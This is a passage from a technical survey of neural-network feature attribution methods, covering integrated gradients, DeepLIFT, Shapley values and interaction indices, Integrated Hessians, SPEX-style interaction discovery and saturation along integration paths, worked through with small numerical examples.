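The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows that gradient × input violates the sensitivity axiom. This axiom applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline, so it detects saturation but not the failure caused by scoring features one at a time. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity but still gives zero to both inputs of the two-input network, which the completeness axiom rules out.

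DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity, but Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it violates implementation invariance. Consider the networks

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

They differ only in whether the 1 is subtracted after or before the ReLU on x₁. This could matter only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0, so f and g are the same function. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both outputs are 1:

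| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The difference arises because DeepLIFT uses only each unit's starting and ending values. In g, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule gives that unit a multiplier of 1. Along the straight line, however, the sum first drops below zero, and the unit is inactive for half of the path. In f, the sum goes from −1 to 1, and the multiplier of 0.5 happens to match the true average slope.

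Training can produce either network depending on the random initial weights, so two people could get different explanations of identical behaviour. The practical harm may be modest, since Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar scores on most of the networks they tried.

### Other paths

IG follows a straight line, but any route from the baseline to the input would also give complete scores. The methods that add up gradients along some route are called path methods. If the route is γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, the score of feature i is

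∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

which is the feature's slope multiplied by the rate at which the feature is moving, added up along the way.

Different routes can give very different scores. In the two-input network, if we raise i₁ from 0 to 1 before raising i₂, y increases only while i₁ is changing, so the scores are 1 for i₁ and 0 for i₂. Raising i₂ first reverses the scores. Averaging the scores from the two routes gives the Shapley values, 0.5 each, and the straight-line route gives the same result.

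Because the route matters so much, choosing the straight one needs a justification. Sundararajan and colleagues offered a two-part argument in 2017, but both parts turned out to have gaps. They first claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy all the axioms, but thought they required too much computation for large networks.

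### A detour that satisfies the axioms

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attribution scores must be allowed to be negative. Without the rule against negative shares, the theorem no longer excludes routes that double back.

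Their counterexample is F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points, and x₂ has not changed at all. The route goes around three sides of a square:

| Part of the route | Change in F | Feature that moves |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | x₂ |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | +1 | x₁ |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | −1 | x₂ |

The scores, 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, add up to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths. No such path or average could give a negative score here, because F never falls when either feature rises. The straight-line path gives both features a score of 0.

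So the four axioms allow some absurd methods, and the first claim is false. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two other uniqueness arguments published in 2020. They left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms must be a mixture of paths, which may include detours.

They repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may have a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. The detour violates the axiom. With it added, the only methods left are monotone path methods and averages of them.

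The proof turns the network into a cost function. For a smooth network on a bounded range of inputs, we can add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum. By linearity, subtracting the linear function's scores leaves the network's scores. The result also extends to ReLU networks, as long as the paths do not run along the creases.

### A curved path that satisfies symmetry

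Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second claim. Symmetry restricts a method only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In every other case, the path can be curved.

They constructed a rule that uses the straight line whenever symmetry applies and a curve otherwise. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), for example, their path is (t + t², t²). On the two-input network, y rises until the inputs add up to 1, which happens at t = 0.5, when the inputs are 0.75 and 0.25. Both slopes are 1 until then and 0 afterwards, so the scores are also 0.75 and 0.25. The straight line gives 2/3 and 1/3, although both methods satisfy symmetry.

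Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a justification. But researchers have proposed other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the model in order to reduce noise, and comes with a proof that it preserves symmetry.

### The 2025 characterisations

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) closed this gap with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires scores to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The paper proves that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

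We can change units so that any baseline and input that differ in every feature become all zeros and all ones. Symmetry then requires all the features to move together along the diagonal. Changing the units back turns the diagonal into a straight line between the original points. The curved path fails this requirement. If we measure i₁ in units twice as large, the input (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), the rule switches to the straight line, and the scores change from 0.75 and 0.25 to 2/3 and 1/3.

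Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also showed that IG is the only method satisfying certain sets of axioms, without limiting the candidates to path methods. One result uses linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. Another result replaces proportionality with a rule for comparing slopes. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change must not be greater either.

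IG can also be characterised by how it divides credit for products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, because x₁ appears in 100 of the 101 factors, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. IG is the only method that divides all such products in proportion to their exponents and extends this division consistently to the smooth functions that sums of them can approximate.

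These theorems show which axioms lead to IG, but users still have to decide whether they want those axioms. They might not want them for the two-input network at (2, 1). Its output depends only on i₁ + i₂, so proportionality and completeness together force the scores 2/3 and 1/3. Either input alone would have produced the full output, and someone who thinks both should therefore get equal credit will prefer the Shapley values of 0.5 each and reject proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and Sarpong and Commey likewise treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep.

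## Two inputs that matter only together

The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two inputs. It is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 3). Raising only one input leaves the output at 0, because min(1, 0) and min(0, 3) are both 0. The output therefore needs both inputs, unlike in the two-input network that computes "or", where either input was enough to produce the full output.

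Gradient × input nevertheless gives x₁ all the credit. Near (1, 3) the output equals x₁, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, and the scores are also 1 and 0. Integrated gradients (IG) gives the same scores. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₂ is three times x₁, so the output equals x₁ and the slope for x₂ is always 0. Saturation does not cause this, since the slopes are the same along the whole line.

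DeepLIFT needs a network to work on, and Shrikumar and colleagues build the minimum from a single ReLU:

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

o = x₁ − h

At (1, 3), the difference inside the ReLU is −2, so h is 0, as it was at the baseline. The Rescale rule therefore gives h a multiplier of 0/(−2) = 0, and neither input contributes through h. As a result, x₁ scores 1 from its direct contribution and x₂ scores 0. The scores swap at (3, 1), where h is 2 and its multiplier is 1. There, x₁ contributes 3 directly and −3 through h, for a total of 0, and x₂ scores 1.

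| Method, at (1, 3) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Occlusion counts the output twice. Only the Shapley value gives both inputs credit and still adds up to 1.

### Computing the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For attribution, the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

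φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the minimum at (1, 3) there are only two orders:

| Order of switching on | Change due to x₁ | Change due to x₂ |
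|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The result depends on how we define an absent feature. We can replace it with a fixed baseline value, or average the output over the values that the missing features tend to have in the data, given the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that when features depend on one another, definitions that account for the dependence give different Shapley values from definitions that ignore it.

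### Is the one-sided score wrong?

Shrikumar and colleagues call the one-sided score misleading. At (3, 1), the Rescale rule credits x₂ for an effect that passes through h, but the score doesn't show that this effect depends on x₁. x₂ has the effect only because there is an x₁ for it to cancel. If x₁ were 0, h would stay at 0 whatever the value of x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss the minimum at (1, 3) and describe x₁ as the critical variable. They consider the choice between IG's answer and the Shapley values "somewhat subjective".

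The two answers suit different questions. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 doubles the output, while changing x₂ from 3 to 2 or to 30 has no effect, so scores of 1 and 0 are useful for finding the bottleneck. They are less useful for finding which inputs the prediction needed, because without x₂ the output would be 0. IG also gives scores of 1 and 0 for F = x₁, which ignores x₂.

One-sided scores are also unstable where the inputs are nearly equal. IG attributes the whole output to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. The Shapley values are 0.5 each in both cases.

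The theory surveyed by Deng and colleagues treats an attribution method as a way of dividing among features both the effects they have separately and the effects they have only jointly. In the minimum, the separate effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1. Occlusion gives the whole joint effect to each feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally. The survey lists three principles for dividing effects correctly. Occlusion and gradient × input violate them, but IG, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT all satisfy them, so the principles can't be used to choose among those three methods.

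Sundararajan and colleagues object to the Shapley value on practical grounds. Sampling a few orders reduces the computation, but for an image of 100 by 100 pixels each order still takes 10,000 runs of the network. The calculation also uses mixtures of the input and the baseline, such as (1, 0) and (0, 3) here. In a real network these mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data, which they suspect could distort the scores.

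### The RevealCancel rule

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule applies the Shapley idea inside the network, at a cost that does not grow with the number of orders. At each nonlinear unit, it adds up all the inputs that push the unit above its baseline and, separately, all those that push it below. It then treats these two sums as the only two players. Let f be the unit's function, x⁰ its input at the baseline, and Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ the two sums. The positive part of the unit's change is

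Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)].

This is the average of the positive sum's effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second. The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the signs swapped.

For the minimum at (1, 3), the ReLU receives +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂, starting from 0:

| Order | Effect of +1 on h | Effect of −3 on h |
|---|---|---|
| +1, then −3 | 1 | −1 |
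| −3, then +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The total change in h is still 0, but the rule separates it into two effects that cancel. Because o = x₁ − h, each effect changes sign at the output. The score of x₁ is its direct contribution minus 0.5, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score of x₂ is also 0.5. Both match the Shapley values. In general, the rule gives each input half of the minimum.

The match may not hold in other networks. In the "or" network at (2, 1), both inputs push the hidden unit in the same direction, so RevealCancel puts them in the same sum and gives them the same unequal scores as the Rescale rule does.

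### Finding GATA1 and TAL1 together

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated DNA in which they controlled which features mattered. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network with three outputs, one each for detecting GATA1, TAL1 and both together.

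They then located the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the scores of the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 a high score for the TAL1 output and a low one for the GATA1 output. For the output that detects both, it should score both motifs highly, and even higher in sequences that contain both.

Gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes missed TAL1 on that last output, giving strong matches a total score of zero or less in sequences that contained both motifs. A researcher would conclude from those scores that the output depended only on GATA1. RevealCancel gave every strong match a positive score.

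Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input, also missed no relevant motifs, but it gave TAL1 positive scores on the output that detects GATA1, where TAL1 is irrelevant. On the output that detects both, its scores for TAL1 were no higher when GATA1 was present. A method can therefore find every relevant motif without capturing how the motifs combine.

When Shrikumar and colleagues used RevealCancel throughout the network, it gave noisy scores to letters outside the motifs. The noise fell when they used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and the Rescale rule in the two convolutional layers. They think the convolutional units act as motif detectors and that an input too weak to activate one is therefore noise.

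Suppose a detector max(0, x − 5) with a baseline of 0 receives +6 from its positive inputs and −4 from its negative ones. The sum, 2, is below the threshold of 5, so the detector stays off and the Rescale rule assigns zero to every input. But +6 alone would have activated the detector, so RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to the positive inputs and −0.5 to the negative ones. The same calculation gives x₂ credit in the minimum example. Whether such a cancellation is a real dependency or noise depends on what the unit does in the network, which the rule doesn't take into account.

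The ranking was different in the digit-erasing experiment, where RevealCancel did best when applied to every layer. Users may therefore have to choose the rule for each layer separately, based on some idea of what that layer computes.

### AND and OR receive the same scores

Splitting the credit equally, as the Shapley value does, fixes the minimum but hides something else. For inputs of 0 and 1, the product x₁x₂ computes AND, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ computes OR. Both are 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). For AND, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which grows from 0 to 1 along the straight line. For OR it is 1 − x₂, which falls from 1 to 0. The average is 0.5 either way:

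| Function | Slope of each input at (1, 1) | IG score of each input | Output after removing one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The three models behave differently when an input is missing, but their IG scores are identical. Changing the path or the rule would not help if the method still satisfies completeness and symmetry. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal, so both scores are 0.5 for all three functions. The slopes do differ between the models, but for OR they are both zero, as they would be for a model that ignores both inputs.

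To tell the functions apart, we need a number for the pair. The interaction between two features is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for:

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0).

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes the interaction between two features as a signed sum over their four on/off patterns. The sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 0 for the average. A positive interaction means that the features have a larger effect together than their separate effects added up, and a negative one means that their effects overlap.

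### Interactions among many features

With more than two features, the interaction between a pair can depend on which other features are present. In a three-way AND, x₁x₂x₃, the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is +1 when x₃ is on and 0 when it is off. The Shapley interaction index averages over these contexts. For the pair i and j it is

Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)],

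where T runs over all sets of the other features. For the three-way AND, both contexts have a weight of ½, so the index is +0.5. With only two features, there is nothing to average, and the index is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

The averaging matters because testing a pair with the other inputs fixed can miss an interaction, just as testing one feature at a time can. In a three-way OR with all inputs on, x₃ alone keeps the output at 1, so switching x₁ and x₂ on or off, separately or together, has no effect and their interaction is 0. With x₃ off, it would be −1. The index averages the two cases to −0.5, so it still detects the overlap.

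### Applying integrated gradients twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed a gradient-based alternative called Integrated Hessians. The IG score of a feature is itself a function of the input, so one can apply IG to it and ask how much each other feature contributed to that score. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

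The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other moves. It is 1 everywhere for AND and −1 everywhere for OR, and the integral of αβ is ¼. The interaction scores are therefore +¼ and −¼. What remains of each feature's IG score is its main effect, Γᵢᵢ:

| Function at (1, 1) | Main effect of each input | Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁, each | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
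| OR | ¾ | −¼ | 1 |

The four numbers add up to the change in output, a property that Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness. In exchange, the main effect is harder to interpret. Each input of AND gets a main effect of ¼, although neither has any effect alone, because the method divides the product x₁x₂ equally among all four entries.

Taking the second derivative only at the input is simpler but fails for the same reason as the plain gradient. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. The network's output was flat around all four input patterns, so its second derivatives there were zero. IG gave the same scores at (1, 1) as at (0, 0), where nothing had changed from the baseline. Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction at (1, 1), where each input cancels the effect of the other.

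ReLU networks are a further obstacle because they are made of flat pieces joined at creases, so the second derivative is zero on every piece and undefined at the creases. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, (1/k) · log(1 + eᵏˣ), which rounds off the corner. A larger k follows the ReLU more closely but requires more points to approximate the integral. For a one-layer network, their upper bound on the number of points grows with the square of k.

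Rounding the crease does not help much if the path stays away from it. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the straight line touches the crease x₁ = x₂ only at the origin, so Integrated Hessians gives an interaction close to 0 that shrinks further as k grows, whereas the Shapley interaction index is +1. Averaging over several baselines, as Janizek and colleagues do when no single baseline is natural, can reduce the problem because some of the lines cross the crease. In their tests on simulated data that included sums of pairwise minima and maxima, the method's scores matched the true interactions better than those of competing methods.

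They also applied the method to a language model trained to judge film reviews. In "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny". When several negative adjectives described the same film, they interacted positively. One negative adjective is enough to make a phrase negative, and each further one adds less. OR has the same overlap, but the signs are reversed here because the words push the score down.

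In a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, the presence of Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its attribution score varied widely between samples. A strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, explained part of the variation, and separate data on the drugs supported this. Janizek and colleagues warn that interaction scores, like attributions, describe the model and may not describe the biology.

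### Interaction maps for DNA

It takes less computation to change one feature and measure how the attribution scores of the others change. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) defines the interaction of a target feature with a source feature as the target's score in the original sequence minus its score after the source is mutated. One backward pass scores every target, so mapping all pairs among n features takes one pass for the original sequence and one for each source, or n + 1 passes if each source has a single mutation.

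The size of the interaction depends on the attribution method, as AND and OR show when we set x₁ to 0 and watch the score of x₂:

| Function | Gradient × input: before, after | Interaction | IG: before, after | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0 | +1 | 0.5, 0 | +0.5 |
| OR | 0, 1 | −1 | 0.5, 1 | −0.5 |

The interaction can also depend on which input is set to 0. For the minimum at (1, 3), setting x₂ to 0 lowers the gradient × input score of x₁ from 1 to 0, an interaction of +1. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the score of x₂ at 0, so the interaction is 0. A user who computes only one direction could miss the dependency.

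Greenside and colleagues first tested the maps on 60,000 simulated sequences. The network had to recognise sequences that contained the motifs of two proteins, ELF1 and SIX5. The motifs of two others, AP1 and TAL1, appeared at random as decoys. The network classified every held-out sequence correctly. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs had strong interaction scores, whether the researchers used DeepLIFT or gradients.

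They then studied a network trained on real data about where GATA1, TAL1 and a related protein bind in human blood cells. Mutating a GATA1 motif often lowered the score of a nearby TAL1 motif, which fits laboratory evidence that the two proteins bind together. Interactions were strongest when the motifs lay within 20 letters of each other, although some strong ones spanned about 70 letters. These long-range interactions are plausible because another group had found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affected TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away.

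The maps have the same weaknesses as the attribution method used to compute them. With gradient × input, the map for a three-way OR contains only zeros, because the remaining two inputs keep the output flat after any single mutation. With IG, mutating one input raises the score of each of the others from 1/3 to 1/2, so the map shows the overlap. Greenside and colleagues recommend comparing several attribution methods and interpreting only sequences that the network predicts correctly.

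### The number of pairs

A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 10,440 pairs for a DNA sequence of 145 letters, 499,500 for a text of 1,000 words, and about 11 billion for the colour values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The 1,000-word text also has about 166 million groups of three words. Computing exact Shapley interactions requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of features, which means more than a million runs for 20 features.

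Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on networks with 5, 50 and 500 features. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, was slower than the others for 5 features but scaled better, because a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel. They estimated that even a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. On a simulated task where they could compare accuracy, that approximation was the only method to match or beat Integrated Hessians.

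Recent methods avoid listing the pairs by assuming that few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption, finding that most interactions in the models it examined were close to zero and only a small fraction were large.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this sparsity to explain language models. Its example is a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which makes little sense for either word. The positive meaning comes from the pair, and masking "never" alone turns the model's prediction negative.

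SPEX runs the model with different sets of words masked. It represents the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words, and looks for the few large terms. It chooses the masks according to an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX can then work out the important groups from the outputs without searching through all possible groups. It handles about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On new masks, it reconstructed the model's output up to 20% more faithfully than methods based on single-word scores.

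SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by also assuming that when a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups within it usually do too. This held for more than 80% of the subgroups they checked in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

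On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% more faithfully than the best method that ignores interactions. It kept improving with additional runs after the simpler method had stopped. These figures measure how well it predicts the output for random masks, which typically hide about half of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar mixtures also applies here, because a model may handle a text full of gaps differently from the original.

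ProxySPEX also explains the trees, which only approximate the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP. Because interaction indices are linear, the model's interactions equal those of the trees plus those of the error, which is the model's output minus the trees'. ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly, using a formula whose computation does not grow exponentially with tree depth, and can estimate the second part from the runs already made.

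Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors, often by orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX, the previous best method for small numbers of runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ, the previous best for large numbers. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which could favour ProxySHAP because it uses trees to imitate models, but it kept its advantage on neural networks.

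The correction for the trees' error is less reliable. For groups of k features, its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs, so the correction can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With larger inputs, users usually have to accept the trees' interactions uncorrected.

Exact methods still take exponential time. *TT-FSI* (2026) computes a variant called faithful Shapley interactions and reduces the memory required for n features from an amount that grows as 4ⁿ to one that grows as n², but its running time still at least doubles with each added feature.

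## Flat stretches along the integration path

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by averaging each feature's slope over the whole line from the baseline to the input. If the output levels off early, most of the slopes in that average come from a region where the output no longer changes. This was harmless in the small saturated networks above, because their slopes were zero wherever the output was flat. In large image classifiers, the slopes in flat regions can be far from zero.

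Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect in three ImageNet classifiers. For a photograph of a harvester, the logit of Inception-v3 rose over roughly the first third of the path and then stayed almost constant. The researchers split the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise and computed separate scores for the two parts, which add up to the IG scores. These are the averages over 2,500 images:

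| Network | Position of the split (0 to 1) | Total absolute score after the split, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 |

The second part of the path accounts for only a tenth of the logit's rise, but in Inception-v3 its scores were about two and a half times as large as those from the first part. Moving the split to 99% of the rise lowered that ratio only to 1.60. The slopes are steepest while the logit rises, but they stay well above zero afterwards, and the flat part of the path is longer than the rising part.

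The flat and rising parts of the path also highlight different pixels. In Inception-v3, the cosine similarity between their maps was 0.26, where 1 means the same pattern. The full IG map resembled the flat part's map (0.88) more than the rising part's (0.63).

### Contributions that cancel

The output's rate of change along the line is the sum of the features' contributions, so it can be zero when large contributions cancel each other out. A single feature's contribution has nothing to cancel it, so a flat output means that the slope is zero.

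*Guided Integrated Gradients* includes a photograph for which the output's rate of change was close to zero from α = 0.3 onwards, while the gradient stayed large. Over that stretch, the contributions of different pixels cancel each other. But each pixel's own contributions build up along the path, because gradients at different points tend to resemble one another. If a pixel's slope kept changing sign instead, its contributions would average out and its score would be small.

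A function with three inputs shows how this works:

F = min(1, 4x₁) + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three inputs equal α. The last two terms cancel, so F = min(1, 4α), which is flat after a quarter of the path. The slopes of x₂ and x₃ are 0.5 and −0.5 throughout:

| Part of the path | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 1 |
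| Flat three quarters | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Whole path (IG) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Three quarters of the scores of x₂ and x₃ come from the flat part of the path, where F does not change. With twenty such pairs of inputs instead of one, the absolute scores would total 15 in the flat part and 6 in the first quarter. That is a ratio of 2.5, about the same as in Inception-v3.

### The case for keeping the flat part

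The same example gives a reason to keep these scores. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers F from 1 to 0.5, and setting x₃ to 0 raises it to 1.5. The inputs do not interact, so occlusion, the Shapley value and IG all give x₁, x₂ and x₃ scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. Dropping the flat part would shrink the scores of x₂ and x₃ to 0.125 and −0.125, although their effect on F would be the same.

The size of the cut depends only on how quickly x₁ saturates. If we replace 4x₁ with 40x₁, F is flat after a fortieth of the path, and the scores of x₂ and x₃ from the rising part shrink to ±0.0125. The ranking can change too. A fourth input that added 0.2 to F within the first quarter would outrank x₂, even though removing x₂ would change F more.

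So the slopes in a flat stretch may be steady effects that offset one another, as here, or they may be noise. To find out which is more common in image classifiers, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking, and an area of 0 would mean that the highest- and lowest-scored pixels mattered equally. In Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the rising part of the path, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for the flat part, and the order was the same in the other two networks. The flat part therefore contains some useful information, but less than the rising part.

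The attributions in these experiments were for the logit. Computing them for the probability p instead shrinks the gradients along the flat part of the path when p is close to 1, because the gradient of p includes the factor p(1 − p). If p levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24, so those gradients still contribute to the attributions.

### Cutting the path or reweighting it

The simplest remedy, now known as Left-IG, keeps only the scores from before the split. It ranked pixels better than full IG, and in all three networks it was less sensitive to small changes in the image. It doesn't satisfy completeness, because its scores add up to 90% of the change in the output. It doesn't satisfy linearity either, because the position of the split depends on the model, so the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their scores. In the three-input example the split falls at α = 0.225,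 and the scores are 0.9, 0.1125 and −0.1125.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the sharp cut with a weight. Their method (IDG) multiplies the slopes at each point by the output's rate of change there:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ · dF/dα dα

Slopes from flat stretches get a weight of zero, and slopes from steep stretches get a large one. The justification is a new axiom, which requires a point on the path to contribute to the scores exactly when the output is changing there. But the axiom assumes that flat stretches shouldn't contribute, which is the point in dispute. In the three-input example, it excludes the part of the path where x₂ and x₃ get most of their IG scores.

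IDG does not satisfy completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that weighting the path breaks completeness in general. Completeness is guaranteed only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. In the first quarter of our example the weight is 4, so the scores are 4, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4 although F rose by 1.

IDG can break the axioms of IG even when the output never falls, contrary to what Walker and colleagues argue. For example, min(1, 4x₁) alone gets a score of 4 when the output rises by only 1. Their proof changes the variable of integration from α to the output, so it sums slopes over changes in the output, whereas a path method sums them over each feature's own movement. Linearity also fails, since doubling the output quadruples every score. The sign can be wrong too. For F = −x₁ at x₁ = 1, the slope and the weight are both −1, so x₁ gets a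 score of +1 even though it lowers the output.

Walker and colleagues nonetheless found that IDG beat IG, Left-IG and Guided IG on every measure, across 5,000 images and three networks. They used two common tests. The deletion test blacks out pixels from the highest score down and tracks the class probability, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

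Part of the gain came from better sampling. IDG first runs the network at evenly spaced points to find where the logit rises, then computes most of its gradients there. On ResNet101, with evenly spaced points, the insertion score was 0.513 for IG and 0.546 for IDG. The new sampling raised IG to 0.532 and IDG to 0.586, so it contributed slightly more to IDG's score than the weighting did.

### Taking another route

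Three other methods change the path from the baseline to the input. If the baseline stays the same, every path gives scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for our three-input function, because the slope for each input depends only on that input's value. Changing the path can change the scores only where features interact.

At each step in building its path, Guided IG moves only the features with the smallest absolute slopes towards the input, typically 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values. It leaves features with large slopes until later because their slopes may have shrunk by then.

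Because Guided IG adds up gradients along a route, it keeps completeness, and it also satisfies implementation invariance, dummy and symmetry. The paper leaves open whether scores for a sum of models add up, but a small example shows that they do not. Take the models x₁x₂ and 3x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1):

| Model | Order of movement | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
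| 3x₁ | Makes no difference | 3 | 0 |
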